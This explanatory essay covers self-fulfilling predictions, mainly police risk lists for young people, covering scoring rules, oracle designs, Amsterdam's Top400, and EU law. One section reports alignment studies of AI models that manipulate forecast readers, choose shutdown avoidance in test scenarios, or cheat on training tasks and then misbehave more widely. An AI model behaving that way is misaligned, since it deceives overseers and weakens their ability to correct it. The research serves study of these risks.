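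Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the copying favoured learners that benefited from their own earlier influence. With large populations, the system often failed both tests.

Failure also occurred without selection. In three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though the method counted only immediate rewards and involved no copying. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated in the round before, and the method credited that reward to the current move. A police force could make the same mistake by attributing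 an outcome to this year's model when last year's visits caused it.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among learners above 60% accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers had built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify such influence.

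Researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the two small tests but not on the simulated news site. It would not work for the three towns because the prediction there affects the same year's outcome, so a model that moves to a new town each year would still gain by steering the boys in that town.

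### What newer experiments on recommendations add

A recommender can gain by steering people only if its recommendations change what they like. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), researchers told people whether a system predicted they would like or dislike a song, then played it and asked for a rating. The predictions shifted the ratings, even for songs people already liked or disliked. A predicted dislike lowered ratings more among people who trusted the system. This suggests that a system's predictions are more likely to make themselves come true when it has a good record.

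*SimUSER* (2025) used a language model to simulate 50 users and recommended only action and horror films to them. The simulated users came to rate those genres higher, especially after 20 pages of recommendations. But a language model may behave this way because its training text describes people doing so, so the result is weak evidence about real users.

A change in people's tastes also has to reach the system through the data it learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which describes a field experiment, argues that temporarily showing users more of some content has a lasting effect on their feeds only if the system's next update includes their responses. The feed then changes because the system has learned from those responses, even if the users' tastes have not changed. An evaluator who sees a feed and its users drift in the same direction therefore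 cannot assume that the system changed the users.

These experiments show how a recommender could steer people, but none tests whether training a real recommender for accuracy or clicks leads it to do so.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

An obvious remedy is to judge a system only on cases that it could not influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this to an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. It works as follows:

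1. The oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it.
2. In a small share of cases, nobody does. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward, and its operators shut it down before they read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only if its answer stays unread, so it gains nothing from an answer that manipulates the reader. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

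Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and customers read a prediction, their reactions changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on those that were read.

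This flaw matters for a profit forecast but hardly at all for a risk list, because the police need to know the risk without a visit.

The police already have an equivalent of the unread answer in a hold-out group. In the example town, 60% of the held-out boys with an arrest and 40% of those without one would have a recorded offence. The three models then rank in the opposite order:

| θ | Error where officers act on scores | Error in the hold-out group | Difference |
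|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.234 | 0.240 | 0.006 |
| 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.242 | 0.012 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.263 | 0.038 |

The last column shows how much of each model's apparent accuracy comes from its influence on the boys. An assessor can calculate this share without knowing how the developer trained the model, which makes it the most useful test in this section. But the test cannot show whether anyone intended the influence, and it needs the same large groups and undistorted outcome data as any other hold-out comparison.

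Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that leaving an oracle's answer unread is not enough if the operators then ask a second oracle, because the first may predict what will happen after they read the second one's answer. Similarly, if the police withhold a boy's score but his school acts on a score from its own model, the police will learn his risk under the school's treatment, not his risk when left alone. The method also works only for questions with a measurable outcome. Nobody can score a prediction that a treatment will work unless someone gives the treatment even when the answer stays unread.

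*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the system's model of the world. People can then read every real answer, but the forecast is only as good as that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This may stop it from persuading people to release it, but it does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. They say the worst questions to ask such an oracle are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes that outcome likely. Similarly, a risk list gives only a yes or no for each boy, but a yes is enough for an officer to visit his home.

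### Changing how forecasts are scored

Economists and statisticians use proper scoring rules to encourage honest forecasts. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Squared error has this property, but only if the forecast does not affect the outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen *after* making it. They prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than the only honest one. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100%.

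Near an honest forecast, a small lie adds almost no error, and steering the outcome removes many times more. In the example town, the squared gap is zero at the stable prediction of 64.3%. Raising the prediction by one point opens a gap of 0.7 points, which adds only 0.00005 to the error. But it also moves the outcome rate 0.3 points further from 50%, which reduces the uncertainty by about 0.00087.

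Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions to the forecast. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to steer in one model of yes-or-no predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any yes-or-no question with limited feedback, some rule keeps the best forecast as close to honest as desired. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously. In their illustration, a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for being accurate when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same problem, and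 that no rule can provide the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the squared gap. The stable model in the town then gets a perfect score of zero and the steering model gets 0.0056, so steering no longer pays. Since nobody knows the true outcome rate, they estimate the gap from groups of people with the same prediction:

estimated squared gap = (observed rate − prediction)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / (*n* − 1)

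Here *n* is the number of people in the group, and the last term removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. If 135 of 200 boys with a prediction of 75% have a recorded offence, the estimate is 0.0056 − 0.0011 = 0.0045. A police force could calculate this from data it already has. But all correct forecasts score equally well, so in the bank example, a forecast of 90% that causes a run gets the same perfect score as a forecast of 10% that prevents one.

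### Forecasts for each possible action

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action, such as the boy's risk with a visit and his risk without one. If the forecasts affect him only through the decision to visit, neither can change the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast then always exists, even where a single forecast would make itself wrong.

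But the forecaster can still influence the decision. Suppose a football programme would keep 50% of boys out of trouble and police visits would keep 25% out. The police force will choose whichever option has the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads it to choose football, and her average squared error is 0.25, because a rate of 50% is the hardest to predict. If she claims that football would keep only 20% out of trouble, the force chooses police visits. Her forecast for the visits is correct and her error falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie about football, because the programme is never run. This example adapts one by Othman and Sandholm, who proved that with only one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead a decision maker to the best option.

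Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much more accurate she is than the others. An option that is easier to predict then helps them all equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the force towards it. Suppose the true chance for football is 50%, and one forecaster reports it while the other falsely reports 20%. The force believes the more favourable forecast of 20% and chooses football. The liar's expected error is 0.34 and her rival's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. Hudson proves that with this scoring the force picks the best option whenever each forecaster is doing as well as she can given the others' reports, and that only this kind of competitive scoring can achieve this.

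Hudson also trained neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let training take account of how each forecast affected the decision. Networks without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, but their overall accuracy across all the actions got worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this and largely removed the behavior from networks that had already learned it.

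The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two models trained on the same police records may make the same errors, which relative scores will not reveal. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If "visit" can mean a chat about football or a search at 1 a.m., the forecast may influence which of these happens. The police force also has to be willing to act on the forecasts, but Chicago's commanders mostly improvised.

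### Leaving some effects out of the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose changing what the system optimizes so that influencing certain things no longer improves its score. They call these things the delicate state, which for a news site could be the users' interests.

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of science articles and 30% of angry political ones, but a month of angry articles would raise the 30% to 60%. A system that maximizes clicks over a year will show angry articles. Under a path-specific objective, the developer calculates clicks as if the user's interests had developed as they would under some default choice of articles. Angry articles still get only 30%, so the system shows science.

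*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test for such an incentive. If the system could change its score by choosing its effect on the user's interests separately from all its other effects, it has an incentive to control those interests. This requires a causal path from the system's decision through the interests to the score, and the path-specific objective removes that path.

The developer needs a causal model good enough to work out what would have happened under the default, which may be as hard as the original forecasting problem. Krueger and colleagues also point out that this kind of approach removes the incentive but does not prevent the effect. The site might still change its users' interests by accident. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore suggests limiting the change itself, both at each step and in total, relative to what would happen under a baseline policy. Someone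 still has to choose the baseline, and the right choice may depend on the user's culture and stage of development.

The force can't exclude boys' behavior from the objective of its risk list, because the list guides visits that are meant to change that behavior. It could instead judge the model on how well it predicts each boy's risk of offending if he isn't visited, and judge the visits separately on whether they reduce offending.

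Bengio and colleagues propose a similar separation for advanced AI. They would train a predictor only on a fixed dataset and never let the results of its deployment influence the choice between versions, even between saved copies of the same model. If several forecasts would come true once published, separate software would choose between them by explicit rules that people can inspect. Later observations could still enter the data for a new training run, so feedback through retraining could continue, but no version would be chosen for the effects it had caused. The design is theoretical, and its proof that dangerous predictors are unlikely depends on assumptions about training that nobody has yet tested on a full system.

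### When the prediction is about an AI model

Language models are trained on text that includes many predictions about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Because these models learn to continue text, a model described in its prompt as an AI assistant may produce the behavior that its training text associates with AI. Some researchers worry that this could make predictions of misbehavior self-fulfilling.

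Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version used ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the main training data. Two more versions used the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and stories. These documents showed AI systems misbehaving in one version and behaving well in the other.

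The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action would give the model some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown, but would involve misbehaving. They had based the artificial documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and held out the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misbehavior in scenarios that the documents covered | Misbehavior in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
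| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that negative text does harm is mixed. Adding more of it raised misbehavior by only six points, and only in scenarios like those in the documents. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but a model that has read little about AI may also differ in other ways, such as how well it understands the scenarios. Positive text had a much larger benefit, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover.

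Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same additional training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still misbehaved in 34% of the scenarios the documents covered, compared with 9% for the one trained on extra positive text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra negative text misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But when they added negative text only towards the end of the initial training, the harm could persist.

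Positive text also worked when added late. Models that received it throughout the initial training misbehaved in 13.2% of scenarios after the additional training, compared with 15.2% for models that received it only in the last 1% of the initial training. Adding the text lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

These models are far smaller than leading ones, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each version. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. The additional training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading developers now use heavily.

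A related finding resembles labelling theory more closely. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic, who studied models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehavior disappeared if the models had first been trained on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad. The misbehavior seems to have spread because the models had learned to treat cheating as a sign that they were bad, much as Lemert thought a delinquent label could turn ordinary rule-breaking into something worse. Tice and colleagues found that their own positive text did not stop the effects of narrow bad training from spreading in this way.

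## Setting rules for use, review and withdrawal

An overseer can change the effects of a risk list without changing the model. The overseer can decide what officers do about a flagged boy, who is told he was flagged, how he can object, when his name comes off the list and who can shut the list down. Researchers have rarely tested these choices separately, so much of the evidence comes from lists that ran for years before anyone stopped them.

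### What a flag leads to, who knows, and for how long

Stating good aims did not stop the night visits in New South Wales, so an approval should also set limits. For example, it could allow no more than two visits a month and none after 8 p.m., and permit a search only if officers could justify it for a boy who is not on the list.

Budgets matter as much as wording. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers in an English force that has scored every suspect and convicted offender in its database since 2016. The force wanted to prevent offending through earlier support and earlier "incapacitation", which mostly means custody. Marciniak warns that, after years of budget cuts, short spells of custody may crowd out the support. Agencies can respond to a flag only with what they can still afford, so an approver should ask for evidence of funding for youth workers before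 reviewing the model.

Deciding who should know about a flag is harder, because each way of limiting a labelling effect has a drawback. Keeping the list from schools protects a boy's prospects there, but his teachers then can't help. If nobody tells the boy, the list can't damage his view of himself, but it can't deter him either, and he has no chance to object. Nobody seems to have compared boys who knew about their scores with boys who did not. A sensible compromise is to tell the boy and his parents which recorded facts led to the visits and when the visits will end, but not to mention the prediction that he will become a robber.

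An appeal also has to concern something the person can prove, because he cannot disprove a risk score. He can show that a court dismissed a charge, that the police counted one incident three times, or that the visits are excessive.

Old offences should stop counting after a while, and a person's listing should also expire. The English force multiplies a person's risk of reoffending, based on the past two years, by a harm score that adds up the offences in their whole criminal career, with 100 points for a murder and 40 for a burglary. Suppose two men each have a 20% risk of reoffending. One has a single recent burglary and scores 8. The other has one recent burglary and three from his teens, and scores 32. Officers can see how much of the harm is recent, but the teenage burglaries never drop out of the total.

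### Does a human decision-maker break the loop?

Organizations that use risk scores usually leave the final decision to a person, who is free to ignore the score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how Virginia judges used that freedom. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A low enough score came with a recommendation to keep the defendant out of jail or prison.

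The judges responded to the scores. Defendants who just qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all the defendants the tool recommended for diversion got it. Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants the new policy covered with those it did not, before and after it began. They found that judges had shifted punishment from low scorers to high scorers without changing the total, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

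Cases with young defendants show both the value and the limits of letting judges override risk scores. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so defendants under 23 tended to get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
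| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges used their discretion to prevent about three quarters of the extra punishment that the scores would have brought young defendants, who still ended up worse off than they would have been without the scores. This leniency also had a downside. In the published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac calculate that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration overall, while lengthening sentences for young defendants.

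Discretion can also introduce its own bias. Racial disparities did not detectably increase statewide in Virginia, but they did increase in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Police officers may override scores less often than these judges did, because they risk blame. The officers Marciniak interviewed examined the scores critically and weighed them against other priorities, but they feared being held responsible if they ignored a score and a serious incident followed. All seven were "power users" of the software, so their colleagues may have been less attached to it. Virginia judges described a similar pressure, since releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. An overseer can reduce this imbalance by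 requiring written reasons for acting on a flag as well as for ignoring one.

Override statistics can also mislead. Marciniak cites earlier research in which staff who supervised offenders adjusted the data they entered until the score matched their own judgement. The records would then show agreement with the model when the staff had overruled it. Other people cannot question a score because they don't know what goes into it. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool.

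Even conscientious review only weakens the feedback loop and does not remove it. If officers ignored half the flags at random, the feedback strength would halve, and the predictions in the earlier example would settle at about 27% instead of 40%, still above the 20% risk without visits. An officer who reviews flags using the same arrest records as the model will also tend to repeat its errors.

### Selection, notice and exit on Amsterdam's Top400

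Amsterdam has run into most of these problems in its work with teenagers. In 2011 the city launched the Top600, a list of people with records of robbery, burglary and serious violence. The Top400 followed in late 2015, for people aged 12 to 23 who officials thought were heading toward similar crimes. Each of them got a case director, who coordinated the police, schools and care services.

*Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2022), a letter from the mayor to the city council, sets out the rules for entry to the Top400. A young person needed at least two arrests, one of them for a "high impact" crime such as robbery, and three other signs of trouble, such as truancy or an arrest between the ages of 12 and 14. The letter was a reply to *Top400* (PILP, 2022), a critical report that Fieke Jansen wrote for PILP, a Dutch public-interest litigation group, after reading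 more than 4,000 pages of official documents.

Jansen objected that involvement in domestic violence counted as a sign of trouble even if the young person was the victim. The mayor answered that nobody was put on the list for that reason alone. Both may be right, because violence against a boy at home could still put him on the list if he already had the arrests and two other signs.

They also disagreed about whether politicians had pushed to widen the list. It had room for 400 people but held only 222 in 2019, and in the documents a councillor asks whether the city could stretch the criteria. The mayor replied that if the city had relaxed them, the list would have been full. But the city could have relaxed them somewhat and still not found 400 people.

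In July 2016 the city added 125 people with the help of ProKid+, a police model that estimated whether someone aged 12 to 18 would ever commit a robbery, based on their police contacts and those of their family and friends. According to the mayor, everyone selected had also been a suspect at least once, and staff checked each case by hand. But staff were told in an internal briefing not to mention the system's name or the likelihood of offending when they spoke to parents, which made it hard for parents to contest the score. The city used ProKid+ only once. The mayor still considered it scientifically validated, but families could not follow how it weighed the risk factors, and fixed criteria were easier to explain.

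Notice improved in 2018, when the case director or a professional the family trusts began delivering a letter in person and explaining the reasons for the listing. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Person-centred approach*, last changed in September 2025, an analyst, the person compiling the file or the case director can each reverse a selection. All of them work for the program, so a family that objects has to persuade the people who run the list.

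The program also informed a contact person at the young person's school, which then had to report any truancy, or even signs that it was coming. The schools worried that this would damage trust.

Everyone stayed on the list for at least two years. According to the register, a person could then leave if he had not been detained more than once in the previous year. Jansen feared a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which extra police attention would keep people on the list longer. One case director noticed that officers still saw these youths "as the Top400" when stopping them for a missing bicycle light. But the average stay was two years and one month, so most people seem to have left soon after the minimum. This is some evidence against Jansen's fear, at least on average, and also suggests that the fixed minimum kept many people on the list who could have left earlier.

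In the register, the city rates the selection method as low-risk and says the two main dangers are wrongly including someone and wrongly leaving someone out. It does not consider that correctly including a young person might change how he behaves or how closely the police watch him.

### Siblings, and the end of the program

The Top400 also aimed to keep younger brothers and sisters out of crime. Care services screened them and offered support where they saw a need. The mayor cited research indicating that tailored help for young children with behavior problems may lower their later risk. Jansen cited a study of the Top600 in which child-protection services had closely scrutinized siblings' ordinary misbehavior. There was also little evidence to support the sibling approach, and many of the siblings made different choices from their brothers.

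The city has since dropped this aim. Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from a neighbouring town that takes part in the scheme, explains that pursuing it could stigmatize families, because outsiders might assume the siblings were criminals too. Nobody knows whether the help worked. The national justice ministry's research centre, WODC, evaluated the Top600 in 2023 but did not study siblings.

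WODC compared 206 people on the Top600 with similar people who were not on it and found no sign that the program reduced reoffending. The comparison group reoffended slightly less, as the mayor reported in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie WODC onderzoek Top600* (2023). The study relied on matching and did not cover the Top400. NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) reports that the researchers also thought staff had not carried out the program as planned.

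By 2025 the city had renamed the Top400 "Safe Alternative". According to the Amstelveen letter, both lists would stop taking new people in the second half of that year, and a single new approach would replace them in 2026. *Afglijdende jeugd eerder aangepakt* (Hielkema, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the city had recently abolished the Top600. The city was also planning to train 15 to 20 specialist youth workers for people aged 16 to 23, and insisted that this project was no "Top600 light".

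Under the planned replacement for the lists, staff regularly check whether each person still benefits and whether the attention is proportionate, and they let people leave before two years have passed. An independent committee examines legal safeguards, and an outside body periodically measures the effects. These changes address real faults, but police, prisons and city districts can now nominate people, and the partners decide case by case. That makes it harder to compare people on either side of a fixed cut-off. It may also let personal irritation influence who is chosen. That risk existed from the beginning, when officials proposed asking each district for its top ten "troublemakers".

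The Top600 and a Dutch police forecasting model were both withdrawn late. The Top600 had been running for 12 years when WODC published its study, and it ran for about two more. The police used their model, which forecast where burglaries and robberies would happen, for more than ten years before they dropped it at the end of 2025, according to Drimble's *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026).

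### The law in December 2026

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behavior. The Act's preamble mentions data such as nationality, address, debts and type of car.

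The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The word "solely" narrows the ban further, because the Act treats police systems that predict offending partly on other grounds as high-risk, which makes them legal but regulated. A list that combines a score with recent arrests and an officer's review would probably count as high-risk. A score that flags a boy because of his family's police contacts, when he has never been a suspect himself, is much closer to what the Act bans.

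One of the rules for high-risk systems deals directly with feedback. If a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. This leaves several gaps:

- A model that police never retrain does not continue to learn, but visits based on its scores can still change what boys do.
- A force that fits a new model by hand every year might argue that each version has finished learning before it goes into use.
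- A performatively stable model can double the rate of recorded offences without looking biased.

The rule does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The earlier date applies to stand-alone systems such as police risk scores, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

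Many lists may fall outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would probably not have covered Amsterdam's Top400, since analysts only counted arrests and school reports and checked who met every criterion. But a boy on the list would have received the same attention if a model had selected him.

The United Kingdom has no law specifically about predictive policing. Its data-protection law has special safeguards for significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, so a police force can avoid them by having an officer review each flag. London's police ran a list of scored individuals called the Gangs Violence Matrix. In 2022, Marciniak named it as the only one of five well-known programs for predicting individuals' behavior that was still running. That same year, the police settled a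 legal challenge and accepted that they had operated it unlawfully. They closed it in 2024. Amnesty International UK called for a ban on predictive policing in February 2025, reporting that almost three quarters of British police forces used some form of it. That August, the government announced plans for an AI map to predict where crime will happen.

In the United States, the rules are mostly local. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office kept a list of likely offenders that included teenagers. Deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on the list and fined some families for things like overgrown grass. Residents sued, and after more than three years the sheriff's office admitted in a December 2024 settlement that it had violated their constitutional rights. It had already ended the program by then.

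### Why use a list at all?

Without a list, police and youth services still choose whom to watch or help, but they rely on memory and reputation, which leaves outsiders little to check. Marciniak notes the argument by supporters of risk scores that people can at least inspect and adjust an algorithm. A score with a fixed threshold also makes it possible to test whether the attention helps, which is very difficult if officers visit the boys they remember.

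Net-widening is also less of a concern for young people who are already under official supervision. According to the mayor, 88% of those who joined the Top400 in 2022 were already subject to a court-ordered measure such as probation. A case director who stops five agencies from making conflicting demands might reduce the total burden on a family. Doing nothing also harms the people these boys rob or attack.

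These arguments are strongest for a list that gives young people with several arrests access to scarce help, and weak for one that sends officers to a boy who has never been arrested. Better rules also cannot remove the limits of prediction. Stevenson and Doleac found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although they sorted many defendants by risk. Any list will therefore include many people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the help is cheap enough to offer to a whole school, using a score may not be worth the risks.

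### Approving one list, step by step

Suppose six towns want a shared risk list for 13- to 17-year-olds. Across the towns, 1,500 young people score above the threshold, all with at least two arrests. The towns propose that a youth worker, rather than a police officer, visit each young person every two weeks for six months.

Fybish and Susnjak suggest choosing safeguards according to how strongly a model's predictions influence outcomes and how serious the impact is. Here the impact is serious and the influence is unknown, so the towns should assume that it is strong until they have measured it. An approval could have six requirements:

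1. **Evidence before launch.** The towns show that the visits have helped similar young people in a trial, even without a score, and that they have the money for them. They also publish the maximum number of visits and a list of everyone who will know about a flag.
2. **A random comparison.** A lottery gives 750 of the high scorers visits and leaves the other 750 as a hold-out group, whose names the police do not receive.
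3. **Outcome data from outside the loop.** After a year, university researchers ask both groups in confidence what offences they have committed. The police never see the answers. School reports would be a poor substitute, because teachers who know about a flag may watch the pupil more closely.
4. **A stopping rule.** The towns agree before launch which results will end the program.
5. **Notice, appeal and expiry.** The youth worker explains the recorded facts behind each visit. Someone outside the program hears appeals within a month. Every listing ends after six months, and only a new offence proven in court can renew it.
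6. **An independent body that can halt use.** A panel that the police neither appoint nor pay can search the police database itself and suspend the list at any time. Permission lapses after 18 months unless the panel renews it.

For the stopping rule, suppose that 40% of the hold-out group admit to an offence and that the researchers interview 600 people in each group. The rule could look like this:

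| Offending in the visited group, compared with the hold-out group | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least 3 points higher | Stop |
| In between | Repeat once with new people, then stop unless the two rounds together show a fall of at least 4 points |
| At least 6 points lower | Continue, with a new hold-out group |

The rule deliberately requires stronger evidence to continue the program than to stop it. If the visits had no effect, the rule would by chance stop the list in the first round about one time in seven, but let it continue only about one time in 60. If the visits raised offending from 40% to 48%, the rule would stop them about 96% of the time. If they lowered it to 32%, the list would pass the first round about three times in four. If they raised it by three percentage points, the rule would fail to stop them immediately half the time.

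These figures depend on how many young people are interviewed. In the Californian experiment of the 1970s, researchers reached only 115 of 306 juveniles. At that rate, the six towns would interview about 280 people in each group, and the margin of error would grow from 5.5 points to about 8. The young people the visits had harmed might also be the least willing to talk. The rule should therefore make a response rate below, say, 70% in either group a reason to stop.

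Each requirement guards against a particular failure and leaves others open:

| Requirement | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before launch | Improvised visits, and help that exists only on paper | Visits that helped elsewhere but harm the young people this model selects |
| Random comparison | Regression to the mean, and offending that the visits cause | Opposite effects on different people, and effects on friends in the hold-out group |
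| Confidential interviews | Better detection that looks like more crime | People who lie or refuse to answer |
| Stopping rule | Officials who explain away a bad result | Harm that appears later, such as a lost job at 19 |
| Notice, appeal and expiry | Wrong records, and listings that never end | Harm to someone whom the model scored correctly |
| Independent body | A police force that ignores its own rules | Contacts that officers never record |

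The panel should also ask about siblings, because the lottery compares only people with high scores. If a visit leads a school to expect trouble from a younger sister, that harm will not appear in either group's interviews unless the researchers also talk to siblings.

Few cities could run this trial alone. If Amsterdam had split the 222 people on its 2019 list into two groups, the margin of error would have been about 13 percentage points, even if everyone had given an interview. A city with a list that size should join a shared trial or offer the help without a risk score.
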